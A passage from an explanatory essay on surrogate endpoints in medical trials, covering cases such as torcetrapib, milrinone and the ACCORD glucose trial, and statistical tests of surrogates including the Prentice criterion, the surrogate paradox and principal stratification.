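A surrogate can also make a good drug look useless. In children with chronic granulomatous disease, white blood cells swallow bacteria but can't kill them, because the cells don't produce a burst of reactive oxygen. Researchers expected interferon gamma, an immune signalling protein, to restore the burst. They first planned to keep the control group on placebo only long enough to measure reactive oxygen production and bacterial killing in the laboratory.

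Before the interferon gamma trial began, the researchers changed the plan to count serious infections instead of relying on two laboratory measures. The drug cut serious infections by 70% but had no detectable effect on either laboratory measure, so it must have worked in some other way. Fleming and DeMets point out that the original design would have led researchers to discard an effective treatment. Hampton's team came close to making the same mistake with beta-blockers.

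### Harm that bypasses the marker

Fleming and DeMets think the most likely explanation for most surrogate failures is that treatments have unintended effects unrelated to the disease process. Milrinone, a drug for heart failure, is one of their examples. In heart failure, the heart pumps too little blood, and patients whose hearts pump less tend to die sooner. Milrinone makes the heart muscle contract harder, and early studies found that it increased the heart's output and let patients exercise for longer.

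The PROMISE trial tested whether patients also lived longer. It enrolled 1,088 people with severe heart failure, who took 10 milligrams of milrinone or a placebo four times a day on top of standard treatment. The investigators designed the trial to have a 90% chance of detecting a one-quarter reduction in mortality. Instead, 29% of patients on milrinone died, compared with 23% on placebo, or about one extra death for every 17 patients treated. The usual explanation is that milrinone strengthens each beat by raising calcium levels inside heart cells, which also makes lethal rhythms more likely and increases the muscle's need for oxygen.

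The FDA approved flosequinan, which relaxes blood vessels and so reduces the heart's workload, because it improved exercise tolerance in patients who had run out of other options. The approval required the manufacturer to complete a mortality trial. In that trial, the relative risk of death was 1.43, and the manufacturer withdrew the drug. Exercise tolerance was more than a surrogate here, because being able to walk further matters to patients in its own right. But patients could not weigh that benefit properly without knowing about the added risk of death.

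When a treatment helps through one mechanism and harms through another, the net effect can depend on who takes it. Fleming and DeMets cite a pooled analysis of 50 trials of older cholesterol treatments, including diets, hormones and several kinds of drug. Cholesterol fell by 10% on average and deaths from coronary heart disease fell by 9%, but deaths from other causes rose by 24% and total deaths rose by 1%. These figures are consistent with coronary disease causing about 70% of the deaths. In a group where it caused only 40%, the same two effects would raise total deaths by about 11%.

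The marker improved in all these trials, but what that implied for patients' health depended on the treatment. In a later trial in Scandinavian heart patients, simvastatin lowered cholesterol by 25% and total mortality by 30%.

### The dispute over torcetrapib

Torcetrapib was the first CETP blocker to reach a large outcome trial, ILLUMINATE. *Effects of Torcetrapib in Patients at High Risk for Coronary Events* (Barter, Caulfield and colleagues, 2007) reports the results for 15,067 patients. All of them took atorvastatin, a standard drug for lowering LDL, and half also took torcetrapib. After a year, HDL in the torcetrapib group had risen by 72% and LDL had fallen by 25%, both in the direction doctors wanted.

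At the end of November 2006, an executive at Pfizer, the manufacturer, told investors that the company was preparing to apply for FDA approval, according to Patient Care Online. Days later, the trial's safety board reported 82 deaths on torcetrapib and 51 on atorvastatin alone, and Pfizer stopped the trial. In the published analysis, the hazard ratio was 1.58 for death (1.14 to 2.19) and 1.25 for major cardiovascular events (1.09 to 1.44).

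If HDL is only a sign, that would explain why raising it did not help, but not why more patients died. Barter and colleagues left two explanations open. Torcetrapib might have had a toxic effect unrelated to CETP, or blocking CETP might itself be harmful, perhaps because the resulting HDL particles do not work properly. Nissen took the second possibility seriously at the time, saying the deaths raised fears of something "uniquely toxic" about the whole approach.

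The first explanation has strong laboratory support. Torcetrapib raised systolic blood pressure by 5.4 mm Hg in the trial and also raised aldosterone, the salt-retaining hormone that baxdrostat blocks. Nurmohamed and colleagues describe experiments in which torcetrapib made adrenal cells release more aldosterone and cortisol, and had similar side effects in animals that have no CETP, where blocking CETP cannot be the cause.

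The rise in blood pressure does not explain all of the harm, though. In the pooled blood pressure trials described earlier, a 5 mm Hg fall reduced cardiovascular events by about 11% in people who already had cardiovascular disease. At that rate, torcetrapib's 5.4 mm Hg rise would increase events by roughly 13%, but events increased by 25%. The drug also lowered LDL from 80 to 58 milligrams per decilitre, which should have prevented some events. Nurmohamed and colleagues estimate that each 38.7 milligram reduction in LDL lowers events by about 22%, which implies a 13% reduction here. The unintended effects would then have had to multiply events by about 1.25 / 0.87 = 1.44. The true figure is probably somewhat lower, because LDL lowering takes several years to have its full effect and the trial lasted only about 18 months.

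The American College of Cardiology's *ILLUMINATE Presented at AHA 2007* (2010) reports that patients whose blood pressure rose more had lower mortality than those whose pressure rose less. This comparison was not randomised, and the patients with larger rises may have been healthier, as in CAST. The hormone explanation has slightly better support from the same kind of evidence. Deaths were more common among patients whose potassium fell sharply or whose bicarbonate rose sharply, both signs of excess aldosterone.

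Patients on torcetrapib had more cardiovascular deaths than patients on atorvastatin alone (49 against 35) and more deaths from other causes (40 against 20), so the causes of death don't suggest a single mechanism either. The other causes included infection (nine deaths against none) and cancer (24 against 14). Excess cortisol weakens the immune system, which might explain the infection deaths, but the counts are small enough that chance could have contributed.

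The review *High-Density Lipoprotein* rejects the side-effect explanation, arguing that a 25% fall in LDL should have cut deaths by 25% and the rise in HDL should have cut them by 75%, so side effects would have had to raise mortality by about 125% to produce the observed result. But this assumes that each percentage change in cholesterol produces an equal percentage change in deaths, which greatly overstates the benefit expected from both markers. The calculation is a better argument against HDL than against side effects. If raising HDL does nothing, side effects need to explain only the much smaller gap calculated above.

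The best evidence on Nissen's worry comes from later CETP blockers. Dalcetrapib, evacetrapib and anacetrapib had little or no effect on blood pressure, and none of them increased deaths in trials that enrolled more than 58,000 patients in total. Torcetrapib's harm therefore very probably came from something specific to that drug rather than from blocking CETP, although researchers have never established exactly how it caused the deaths.

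### Pushing the marker too far

Postmenopausal women with low bone density break more bones, and sodium fluoride stimulates bone growth. Doctors in the United States used it widely for osteoporosis, although the FDA had not approved it. A four-year randomised trial then gave calcium plus either fluoride or placebo to 202 postmenopausal women who already had spinal fractures. According to DeMets, bone density on fluoride rose by 35% in the spine and 12% in the neck of the thigh bone.

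Women on fluoride nevertheless had 72 fractures outside the spine, compared with 24 on placebo, and the evidence of harm comes from this difference. They also had more spinal fractures, 163 compared with 136. DeMets marks the spinal difference as statistically significant, but a split that uneven would arise by chance more than one time in ten even if every fracture were independent of the others.

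The investigators concluded that fluoride made bone denser but more brittle. Density predicts strength in ordinary bone because denser bone contains more of the same material, but fluoride changes the material. The new bone in the spine may also have come partly at the expense of the rest of the skeleton, which would make the spine the wrong place to measure. Density in the shaft of the forearm fell by about 4%.

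In a trial that DeMets describes, vesnarinone, another heart failure drug, appeared to have opposite effects on survival at two doses. At 120 milligrams a day, it improved symptoms and exercise tolerance, but the investigators stopped that part of the trial after 16 deaths on the drug and six on placebo. At 60 milligrams, it improved neither, yet only 13 of 239 patients died, compared with 33 of 238 on placebo. A second trial in 3,833 patients found that 60 milligrams raised mortality too, from 18.9% on placebo to 22.9%. The first trial had measured the right outcome, but with too few deaths to give a reliable answer.

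The most prominent case of pushing a marker too far is the ACCORD trial of blood sugar control, whose main results were published in 2008. In earlier studies of type 2 diabetes, patients with lower HbA1c had fewer heart attacks and deaths, with no obvious level below which the advantage stopped. ACCORD enrolled 10,251 patients with an average age of 62 and a median HbA1c of 8.1%. The intensive group aimed for less than 6%, the level of a person without diabetes, using as many drugs as necessary. The standard group aimed for 7 to 7.9%. Within a year, the median was 6.4% in the intensive group and 7.5% in the standard group.

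After three and a half years, 257 patients in the intensive group had died, compared with 203 in the standard group, a hazard ratio of 1.22 (1.01 to 1.46). The investigators ended the intensive treatment early. The intensive group had fewer non-fatal heart attacks than the standard group (186 against 235) but more cardiovascular deaths (135 against 94). As with encainide and flecainide, the treatment may have made some heart attacks more lethal.

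The most obvious possible cause of the extra deaths was hypoglycaemia, in which blood sugar falls low enough to cause confusion, unconsciousness or a dangerous heart rhythm. Episodes that needed medical help were about three times as common under intensive treatment. Patients who had one were more likely to die in both groups, but among these patients the death rate was no higher under intensive treatment. Other possible causes include weight gain, the speed of the fall in blood sugar, and particular drugs or combinations of them. About 91% of the intensive group took rosiglitazone at some point, compared with 58% of the standard group. The extra deaths could also be due to chance, since the lower confidence limit was 1.01.

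A later analysis of the trial casts doubt on the idea that very low blood sugar killed these patients. Within the intensive group, patients whose HbA1c fell close to 6% had the lowest death rate. Mortality exceeded that of the standard group only among patients whose average stayed above 7% despite treatment. The patients who responded well may again have been the healthier ones, so this does not prove that a low level is safe, but it suggests that the danger came from trying to force blood sugar down in patients who responded poorly. A trial that measured only average HbA1c would have missed that danger.

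In ADVANCE, a similar trial of 11,140 patients, treatment lowered HbA1c to 6.5% with no increase in deaths. Its patients started with a lower HbA1c and approached the target more gradually. AI researchers use the term overoptimisation for a comparable failure, in which optimising a proxy too far makes the real outcome worse.

### The cases compared

| Treatment | Effect on the surrogate | Trial | Clinical result | Likely route | Approved on the surrogate? |
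|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dalcetrapib | HDL up by about a third | 15,871 patients, 31 months | Cardiovascular events: hazard ratio 1.04 | Marker only a sign | No, stopped as futile |
| Pelacarsen | Lipoprotein(a) down by about three-quarters | About 8,300 patients, 4.7 years | Cardiovascular events: 12.3% against 12.1% | Marker only a sign, or treatment too late | No, abandoned |
| Rosiglitazone | Blood glucose and HbA1c down | RECORD: 4,447 patients, 5.5 years | Primary endpoint: hazard ratio 0.99; heart failure: 2.10 | One path among several, plus fluid retention | Yes, in 1999 (US) and 2000 (Europe) |
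| Interferon gamma | No change | Placebo-controlled trial in chronic granulomatous disease | Serious infections down 70% | Benefit the marker missed | No |
| Milrinone (tablets) | Heart output up | PROMISE: 1,088 patients | Deaths: 29% against 23% | Harm that bypassed the marker | No, failed in its outcome trial |
| Flosequinan | Exercise tolerance up | PROFILE | Deaths: relative risk 1.43 | Harm that bypassed the marker | Yes, conditionally, then withdrawn |
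| Torcetrapib | HDL up 72%, LDL down 25% | ILLUMINATE: 15,067 patients, 18 months | Deaths: hazard ratio 1.58 | Harm that bypassed the marker; HDL only a sign | No, stopped before the application |
| Sodium fluoride | Spinal bone density up 35% | 202 women, 4 years | Non-spinal fractures: 72 against 24 | Denser but weaker bone | No, but widely used |
| Intensive glucose lowering | HbA1c 6.4% against 7.5% | ACCORD: 10,251 patients, 3.5 years | Deaths: hazard ratio 1.22 | Disputed; possibly pushed too far | A strategy using drugs already on the market |

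### What biology could have predicted

There were warning signs for some of these harms. The FDA was already worried that drugs that force the heart to beat harder might do long-term damage, as an earlier group of them had, and this worry led to the PROMISE trial. Rosiglitazone caused visible swelling from retained fluid, so it was reasonable to expect more heart failure. Doctors also knew that people whose drinking water is naturally high in fluoride can develop dense but diseased bones.

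Torcetrapib also showed a warning sign in earlier, smaller trials, where it raised blood pressure, according to Medical Xpress' *Major paper informs debate on use of good cholesterol raising drugs* (2007). But anyone who weighed a modest rise in blood pressure against a large improvement in both kinds of cholesterol would have predicted a net benefit. Biology can give us reason to expect a drug to have opposing effects, but we can rarely use it to predict their sizes, which determine whether the patient benefits.

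Markers closer to the disease can help a little. In two trials of torcetrapib with about 1,650 patients in total, researchers used ultrasound to measure the thickness of artery walls in the neck, which is a step closer to the disease than cholesterol. The review *Cholesteryl Ester Transfer Protein Inhibition for Preventing Cardiovascular Events* reports that the drug improved cholesterol but not the artery walls, and that a secondary measure in one trial suggested the walls had got slightly worse. That result was evidence against a benefit, but the ultrasound measurements could not have revealed deaths from infection.

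Researchers can now often check whether a marker causes a disease or is only a sign of it before they run a large trial. They compare people who happen to have inherited higher or lower levels of the marker, much as a trial compares randomised groups. This method produced evidence against a causal role for HDL, though the strongest evidence arrived too late for torcetrapib. It is less reliable for predicting that a drug will succeed. Inherited differences in lipoprotein(a) had suggested that it causes heart disease, and the cardiologists who tested pelacarsen expected the drug to work. Genetic comparisons also can't show a particular drug's side effects.

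*Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*, an article on cancer trials, argues that biological explanations for why a marker fails usually remain speculative, because the data from a trial cannot prove them. It also argues that they are unnecessary, because direct effects of treatment and hidden differences between patients are enough to explain the failure. This argument is fair for a single trial. Torcetrapib is a partial exception, but only because companies went on to test three more drugs with the same target in three more large outcome trials.

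Regulators are now deciding on obicetrapib, a drug with the same target but a different surrogate, LDL. It lowers LDL by more than 40%, and a European Medicines Agency committee recommended it in 2026. LDL is a far better surrogate than HDL, since lowering it with several unrelated kinds of drug has reduced heart attacks. A trial in about 10,000 patients is testing whether obicetrapib also reduces them, but according to MarketBeat's *NewAmsterdam Pharma Maps Obicetrapib Strategy as PREVAIL Interim Nears*, the safety board will not review the interim results until early 2027.

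## Testing a surrogate inside one trial

Biology can suggest how a drug might bypass a marker but rarely shows whether it does, so statisticians have looked for tests they can run on data. They can start with a completed trial that recorded both the marker and the clinical endpoint in every patient. If the marker alone would have led to the right conclusion about the drug in that trial, researchers might trust it in the next one.

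### Prentice's definition

Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed a definition that statisticians still argue about. A variable is a surrogate if a test of the hypothesis that treatment has no effect on it is also a valid test of the hypothesis that treatment has no effect on the true endpoint. Under this definition, treatment affects the true endpoint if and only if it affects the surrogate. The definition covers only whether there is an effect, not its size. Prentice considered asking for more but thought a yes-or-no link would be much easier to apply.

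The definition applies only to a particular comparison of treatments, because a marker that works for one class of drugs may fail for another. Prentice thought blood pressure might work as a surrogate for comparing blood pressure drugs but probably not for comparing cholesterol drugs.

To turn the definition into something researchers can check, call the treatment *Z*, the surrogate *S* and the true endpoint *T*. The treatment must affect both *S* and *T*, and *S* must predict *T*. The key condition, usually called the Prentice criterion, is:

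*f*(*T* | *S*, *Z*) = *f*(*T* | *S*)

The left side is the distribution of outcomes among patients with a given marker value who received a given treatment. The right side is the distribution among all patients with that marker value, regardless of treatment. If the two are equal, patients with the same marker value do equally well whichever treatment they received, so knowing the treatment doesn't improve a prediction based on the marker. Technology companies now use the same condition to predict the long-term results of short experiments.

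The condition matters because the outcomes in a treatment group are an average over marker values, weighted by how common each value is in that group:

*f*(*T* | *Z*) = ∫ *f*(*T* | *S*, *Z*) *f*(*S* | *Z*) d*S*

If the Prentice criterion holds, the first term inside the integral is the same for drug and placebo. The drug then can't change the outcome unless it changes the marker.

A treatment that changes a marker doesn't always change the outcome, even when patients with the same marker level have the same chance of the outcome on either treatment. In *Criteria for the Validation of Surrogate Endpoints in Randomized Experiments*, Buyse and Molenberghs (1998) constructed an example with three marker levels, at which 20%, 50% and 80% of patients have the outcome. On one treatment, 50, 300 and 150 patients are at the three levels, and on the other, 150, 100 and 250. The marker levels differ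 between the groups, but exactly 56% of each group have the outcome because the shifts up and down cancel. Prentice had assumed that exact cancellation doesn't happen, which he thought would usually be a harmless assumption. It can't happen when the marker has only two levels.

Prentice's example shows how demanding the criterion is. Some of his colleagues wanted to evaluate breast cancer screening by counting diagnoses of "advanced" cancer instead of waiting for deaths. Among women without such a diagnosis, the death rate from breast cancer must not depend on screening, so the definition of "advanced" has to include nearly every cancer that might kill. The death rate among women with the diagnosis must not depend on screening either, so the definition also has to be narrow enough that screened and unscreened women with an advanced cancer face the same risk. Broadening the definition to meet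 the first requirement makes the second harder to meet.

Real drugs can easily violate the criterion. Ellenberg describes trials from 1960 to 1975 of diethylstilbestrol, a synthetic oestrogen, for prostate cancer. High doses shrank tumours and delayed the disease more than a low dose or a placebo, but men on the low dose or placebo lived longer, almost certainly because the drug damaged the heart. This violates the criterion because two men whose tumours had shrunk equally would have had different chances of survival depending on their dose.

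Prentice described himself as "somewhat pessimistic" about surrogates in this strict sense. He pointed to a large trial whose intervention reduced blood pressure, smoking and cholesterol but did not produce the expected difference in deaths from coronary heart disease. He suggested that lowering a risk factor may take years to bring its full benefit and may never make up for earlier damage. If so, two people with the same cholesterol today can face different risks because their levels differed ten years ago.

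### Why a trial can refute the criterion but not prove it

To test the criterion, researchers compare treated and untreated patients who have the same marker value. A clear difference in outcomes counts against the surrogate. If they find no clear difference, the surrogate may be good, or the trial may be too small to detect one.

Buyse and Molenberghs's running example, a trial of interferon alfa, shows the problem. People losing their sight to age-related macular degeneration received either the drug or a placebo. The outcome was the loss of at least three lines on an eye chart after a year, and the candidate surrogate was the loss of at least two lines after six months. Interferon turned out to be harmful.

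| Vision at six months | Lost three or more lines at one year, placebo | Lost three or more lines at one year, interferon |
|---|---|---|
| Lost fewer than two lines | 9 of 65 (14%) | 9 of 40 (23%) |
| Lost two or more lines | 30 of 38 (79%) | 38 of 47 (81%) |
| All patients | 39 of 103 (38%) | 47 of 87 (54%) |

The Prentice criterion requires the percentages in the first two rows to be the same for placebo and interferon. They differ slightly, but the differences are not statistically significant, so the surrogate passes the usual test.

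However, the trial had only 190 patients in this comparison. Combining the first two rows gives an odds ratio of about 1.4 for interferon after adjustment for vision at six months, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.7 to 3.0. That interval includes both 1 and the unadjusted odds ratio of 1.9, so the data are consistent with the surrogate capturing all of the drug's harm or none of it.

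A surrogate is thus more likely to pass in a small trial than in a large one, although a validation test should be harder to pass with less data. In a very large trial, almost any surrogate would fail, since few markers capture everything a drug does. Researchers need to know how much of the effect the marker misses.

### The proportion of the effect explained

Freedman, Graubard and Schatzkin (1992), in *Statistical Validation of Intermediate Endpoints for Chronic Diseases*, proposed a measure of this. Researchers fit one statistical model for the effect of treatment on the outcome, and then a second that also includes the marker. The proportion explained is the share of the effect that disappears:

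proportion explained = 1 − (adjusted effect / unadjusted effect)

Suppose a drug has an estimated log hazard ratio of −0.50, which is a hazard ratio of about 0.61. When the researchers add the marker to the model, the estimate shrinks toward zero, to −0.20. The marker then explains 1 − (0.20 / 0.50) = 60% of the effect. If the Prentice criterion held exactly, the adjusted effect would be zero and the marker would explain 100%.

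Although this number is called a proportion, it can fall below 0 or exceed 1. If a drug contributes −0.60 through the marker and +0.10 through a side effect, its total effect is −0.50. Adjusting for the marker leaves +0.10, so the marker "explains" 1 − (0.10 / −0.50) = 120% of the effect. A value above 100% may therefore indicate hidden harm. If a drug worsens the marker but helps patients by another route, the adjusted effect is larger than the unadjusted one and the result is negative. Chance alone can also produce either result.

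Freedman and colleagues tried the method on a trial of cholestyramine, a cholesterol drug, in 3,806 middle-aged men with high cholesterol. Over an average of 7.4 years, 6.9% of the men on the drug had a heart attack or died of coronary disease, compared with 8.8% on placebo. The drug's effect on the log odds was −0.261. After adjustment for cholesterol at one year, it shrank to −0.131, so cholesterol explained about 50% of the effect, with a 95% confidence interval from 7% to 591%.

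The interval is so wide because the calculation divides by the treatment effect. That effect was only about 2.1 times its standard error, so the true value could have been close to zero, and dividing by a number close to zero can give almost any result. Freedman and colleagues calculated that researchers need an effect of at least four standard errors to have a good chance of showing that a perfect surrogate explains even half of it. To reach that threshold, the cholestyramine trial would have needed about 13,000 men instead of 3,806. Even an effect of eight standard errors, which would have taken about 53,000 men, gives only about a 73% chance of showing that the surrogate explains at least three-quarters of the effect.

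Few trials are that large, partly because investigators have no reason to continue a trial long after the drug's benefit is clear. Observational studies often find effects this strong, and Freedman and colleagues thought these studies offered the best opportunities for validation. But they aren't randomised, so their estimates of the treatment effect may be wrong.

The answer also depends on the scale. If a log odds ratio falls from 2 to 1 after adjustment, the marker explains 50% of the effect. On another common scale, the excess odds, the same data give 73%. Often nothing in the data favours one scale over the other.

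Even a perfect surrogate may appear to explain only part of a treatment's effect. Freedman and colleagues note that a man's cholesterol varies between tests, and that a single reading at one year is a poor measure of his cholesterol over 7.4 years of treatment. Adjusting for that reading removes only part of the effect that the treatment has through cholesterol. Total cholesterol may also stand in for something more specific, such as LDL.

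Buyse and Molenberghs suggested replacing the proportion with two numbers. One is the association between the surrogate and the outcome among patients on the same treatment. The other is the relative effect, which is the treatment's effect on the outcome divided by its effect on the surrogate. In the eye trial, the relative effect was about 0.94, since interferon changed the log odds of the surrogate and the outcome by almost the same amount. To predict the next drug's effect from the relative effect, researchers must assume the ratio will stay the same. One trial can't test that assumption, so they need the trial-level association, which comes from many trials.

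### Why adjusting for the marker can mislead

All of these methods compare patients who have the same marker value, but researchers measure the marker after treatment has begun. So randomisation doesn't guarantee that patients with a good marker value on the drug resemble those with a good value on placebo.

In a hypothetical trial, half the patients are robust and have a 90% chance of surviving, and half are frail and have a 50% chance. The drug has no effect on survival. On placebo, only the robust patients have a good marker, but on the drug, half of the frail patients have one too.

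The drug has no effect on survival, so overall survival is 70% in both groups. But among patients with a good marker, 90% survive on placebo and only 77% on the drug, because the drug has added frail patients to that category. Among patients with a bad marker, survival is 50% in both groups. Adjusting for the marker would therefore make the drug appear to have a harmful side effect.

The error can also go the other way. If this drug had a benefit outside the marker that happened to offset the 13-point gap, the Prentice criterion would appear to hold. Both errors are possible because frailty affects both the marker and survival. Patients differed in a similar way in CAST, where those whose extra beats were easy to suppress were healthier to begin with. Researchers can adjust for such common causes, but only for those they know about and have measured. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate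 multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* cites the computer scientist Judea Pearl for the point that comparing patients who happen to have the same marker value differs from fixing the marker by experiment.

Other critics think the criterion itself is the mistake. *On the use of surrogate end points in randomized trials* responds to a calculation for a breast cancer trial. The calculation assumed the Prentice criterion and found that researchers would learn nearly three times as much about the treatment's effect on deaths by measuring predictors of death as by counting the deaths. The mathematics is correct. If the marker captures the whole effect, any further difference in deaths between the groups is noise, and leaving it out makes the estimate more precise. The critics still reject the strategy and propose a different way to judge surrogates. Their suspicion seems reasonable,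 because the extra precision comes from the assumption rather than from observing patients further.

### The surrogate paradox

A treatment can make the average outcome worse even if it acts only through the surrogate, it improves the surrogate on average, and a better surrogate improves the outcome on average. This is called the surrogate paradox, and Ma, Yin and colleagues (2017), in *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox*, credit Chen and colleagues (2007) with pointing it out.

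A side effect can easily produce the paradox, as one probably did with torcetrapib, but the paradox can also occur without one. Suppose that a marker is either good or bad, and that there are two kinds of patient whom doctors can't tell apart. In 80% of patients, the drug switches the marker from bad to good, and a good marker adds 1 percentage point to their chance of survival. In the other 20%, the drug switches the marker from good to bad, and a good marker adds 10 points to theirs.

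| | 80% of patients | 20% of patients | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug's effect on the marker (bad = 0, good = 1) | +1 | −1 | +0.6 |
| Value of a good marker, in points of survival | 1 | 10 | 2.8 |
| Drug's effect on survival, in points | +1 | −10 | −1.2 |

The averages are 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.6 for the marker, 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 2.8 for its value, and 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 10 = −1.2 for survival.

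A researcher who knew only the first two averages would multiply them and predict a gain of about 1.7 points. That calculation is valid only if the patients whose markers improve are typical in how much they benefit from a good marker. Here the drug improves the marker in patients who benefit little from a good marker and worsens it in those who benefit a lot. The true effect equals the product of the two averages plus the covariance, across patients, between the two quantities being averaged, which is −2.88 here.

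The marker results would give no sign of a problem. On placebo, 20% of patients have a good marker, compared with 80% on the drug. Suppose patients with a bad marker have a 50% chance of survival in both groups, while those with a good marker have a 60% chance on placebo and a 51% chance on the drug. Within each group, patients with a good marker are then more likely to survive.

A large enough trial that records survival will show the harm directly, with 52% of patients surviving on placebo and 50.8% on the drug. The Prentice criterion would also fail, since 60% of patients with a good marker survive on placebo and 51% on the drug. That 9-point gap arises only because the patients with good markers in the two groups are different kinds of people, but an analyst might well misread it as a side effect.

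Flecainide may follow a similar pattern, since it suppressed most patients' extra beats but could set off a lethal rhythm in others. That rhythm counts as a worsening of the marker if the marker is a broad measure of abnormal rhythm, but as a side effect if the marker is only a count of extra beats.

The paradox can occur even if survival depends on the marker in the same way for every patient. Suppose survival is 50%, 90% and 95% at marker levels 0, 1 and 2. Without treatment, every patient is at level 1. The drug moves 60% of them to level 2 and 40% to level 0. The average marker level rises from 1 to 1.2, but survival falls from 90% to 77%, because the patients who drop to level 0 lose much more than the others gain. Ju and Geng (2010), in *Criteria for surrogate end points based on causal distributions*, argue that for markers with several levels, researchers may do better to compare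 whole distributions than averages. In this example, comparing distributions would show that the share of patients at the worst level rises from zero to 40%.

### Principal stratification and strong surrogates

One response to these problems, proposed in 2002 by the statisticians Constantine Frangakis and Donald Rubin, is to group patients by the two marker values they *would* have, one on each treatment, rather than by the value they actually had. If the marker can only be good or bad, there are four groups, called principal strata: patients whose marker would be good on either treatment, those whose marker would be bad on either, those whose marker the drug would improve, and those whose marker it would worsen.

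*Hard, harder, hardest* explains that treatment can't change a patient's stratum, so researchers can handle the stratum like a characteristic recorded before the trial, such as age. Comparing drug with placebo within a stratum is therefore a fair randomised comparison, without the confounding that affects the Prentice criterion.

A principal surrogate must satisfy what Frangakis and Rubin called causal necessity, which means that the drug should not, on average, change the outcome among patients whose marker it would not change. *Surrogacy Validation for Time-to-Event Outcomes with Illness-Death Frailty Models* (Roberts, Elliott and Taylor, 2022) adds that researchers also hope to see an overall effect on the outcome among patients whose marker does change. *Evaluating Causal Effect Predictiveness of Candidate Surrogate Endpoints* (Gilbert and Hudgens) extends the idea to a surface that shows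 how well the drug's effect on the marker predicts its effect on the outcome.

Nobody can see which stratum a patient belongs to, because each patient in an ordinary trial receives only one of the treatments. In the example of the paradox, the share of good markers rises from 20% to 80%. The drug could have improved the marker in 80% of patients and worsened it in the other 20%, or improved it in 60% and worsened it in none. Both possibilities produce the same marker data.

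Researchers therefore have to add assumptions. Roberts and colleagues studied a prostate cancer trial, using the cancer's spread to distant parts of the body as the surrogate for death. Some quantities in their model describe how a patient's result on one treatment relates to the same patient's result on the other. No data can reveal these quantities, so the researchers tested how much their conclusions changed under different assumptions.

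Principal surrogacy doesn't rule out the paradox either. Causal necessity can fail only in patients whose marker the drug doesn't change. In the worked example, the drug changes every patient's marker, so the marker passes automatically.

Steffen Lauritzen, another statistician, proposed a stricter standard in 2004, the strong surrogate, which requires the treatment's entire effect on the outcome to pass through the marker. This is the single causal chain from the previous section. It excludes every side effect, but the marker in the worked example also meets this standard, and the drug still lowers survival.

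A strong surrogate offers some protection. Ma and colleagues prove that a drug that acts only through a two-valued marker can't harm anybody if it worsens nobody's marker and a good marker value harms nobody. Weaker criteria don't guarantee this. Ma and colleagues construct a case in which the Prentice criterion holds, no patient's marker gets worse, and a good marker value harms no patient, yet the drug harms 23.5% of patients while improving the average outcome by 3 percentage points. They mention warfarin, which prevents strokes but can cause fatal bleeding, as a drug that might help most patients while killing some.

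### Conditions that rule the paradox out

VanderWeele (2013), in *Surrogate measures and consistent surrogates*, considers when a surrogate gives the right direction. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* sets out the three questions that he suggests researchers ask:

- Might the treatment harm patients by a route that bypasses the surrogate?
- Might something else cause both a good surrogate and a good outcome?
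- Might the treatment change the surrogate in different people from those for whom the surrogate matters?

Torcetrapib illustrates the first problem, HDL cholesterol the second, and the worked example the third. Researchers can have more confidence in the surrogate if all three problems are probably absent, but deciding this is largely a matter of judgement. They can get some evidence on the third problem if the marker responds quickly and returns to normal afterwards, as blood pressure usually does. In that case, they can give each patient the drug and the placebo in turn and count those whose marker gets worse.

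Other statisticians have looked for conditions that depend only on observed data. Ma and colleagues describe two that Wu and colleagues proposed in 2011. The first is that in at least one treatment group, average outcomes never get worse as the marker improves. The second is that treated patients do at least as well as untreated patients with the same marker value. If, for every possible threshold, the drug also increases the share of patients whose marker exceeds it, the average outcome can't get worse.

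The argument takes two steps. Start with the untreated patients. Giving them the treated group's better marker values can only raise their average outcome, because better markers go with better outcomes. Replacing the untreated outcomes at each marker value with the treated outcomes, which are at least as good, can only raise it further. (If the first condition holds only among treated patients, the same steps work in the opposite order.)

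This argument needs only the averages that the trial recorded. It doesn't require that the marker causes the outcome, or that there are no hidden common causes. It would also have revealed the problem in the worked example, in which treated patients with a good marker did worse than untreated ones. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) gives more conditions of this kind.

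| Condition | Can a trial that recorded both marker and outcome check it? | Can a new trial that records only the marker check it? |
|---|---|---|
| The marker predicts the outcome | Yes | No |
| Prentice criterion | It can refute it but not prove it | No |
| Principal surrogacy | Only with added assumptions | No |
| Strong surrogate | Not without added assumptions | No |
| No hidden common causes | No, only measured causes | No |
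| At each marker value, treated patients do at least as well | Yes, within the limits of chance | No |
| The drug improves the whole distribution of the marker | Yes | Yes |

The last column shows the difficulty. Once a trial has recorded the outcome, researchers can see directly whether the drug helped, and they have little need of a surrogate. They want to use the surrogate in the next trial, with a new drug or new patients, where they can check almost none of these conditions and have to assume that the relationship between marker and outcome still holds. *CONSORT-Surrogate*, the reporting guideline cited earlier, calls the Prentice criteria "conceptually important but of limited usefulness in practice".

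Recent work tries to measure how much could go wrong if that assumption fails. *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox* (Hsiao, Tian and Parast, 2025) uses one trial that recorded both the marker and the outcome, and a second that recorded only the marker. The method lets the relationship between marker and outcome differ in the second trial by a controlled amount, then estimates the range of possible treatment effects on the unmeasured outcome. From this, the researchers calculate how plausible the paradox is, and they applied the method to two HIV trials. The result depends on how large a difference they allow, and a single earlier trial gives them little basis for choosing. *A Functional-Class Meta-Analytic Framework for Quantifying Surrogate Resilience* (Hsiao and Parast, 2026) therefore uses several completed trials to estimate the probability of the paradox in a new one. This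 makes the estimate better grounded, although a drug with a new mechanism may depart from the earlier pattern more than any previous drug did.

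## Testing a surrogate across many trials

One trial can't show whether the ratio between a drug's effects on the surrogate and on the clinical endpoint will hold for the next drug. With results from 20 trials, researchers can plot each trial's two effects against each other and see whether the points lie near a line. *The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments* (Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues, 2000) turned this idea into a method. *Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints Based on Meta-Analysis with Surrogate Indices* (Stijven and Gilbert, 2025) calls that method the gold standard for evaluating surrogates.

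### How the method works

Researchers start by collecting randomised trials that recorded both endpoints, ideally with each patient's data and not just the published averages. Within each trial *i*, they fit two models, where *Z* is 1 for patients on the treatment and 0 for controls:

*S* = *m*ᵢ + αᵢ*Z* + *e*

*T* = *n*ᵢ + βᵢ*Z* + *u*

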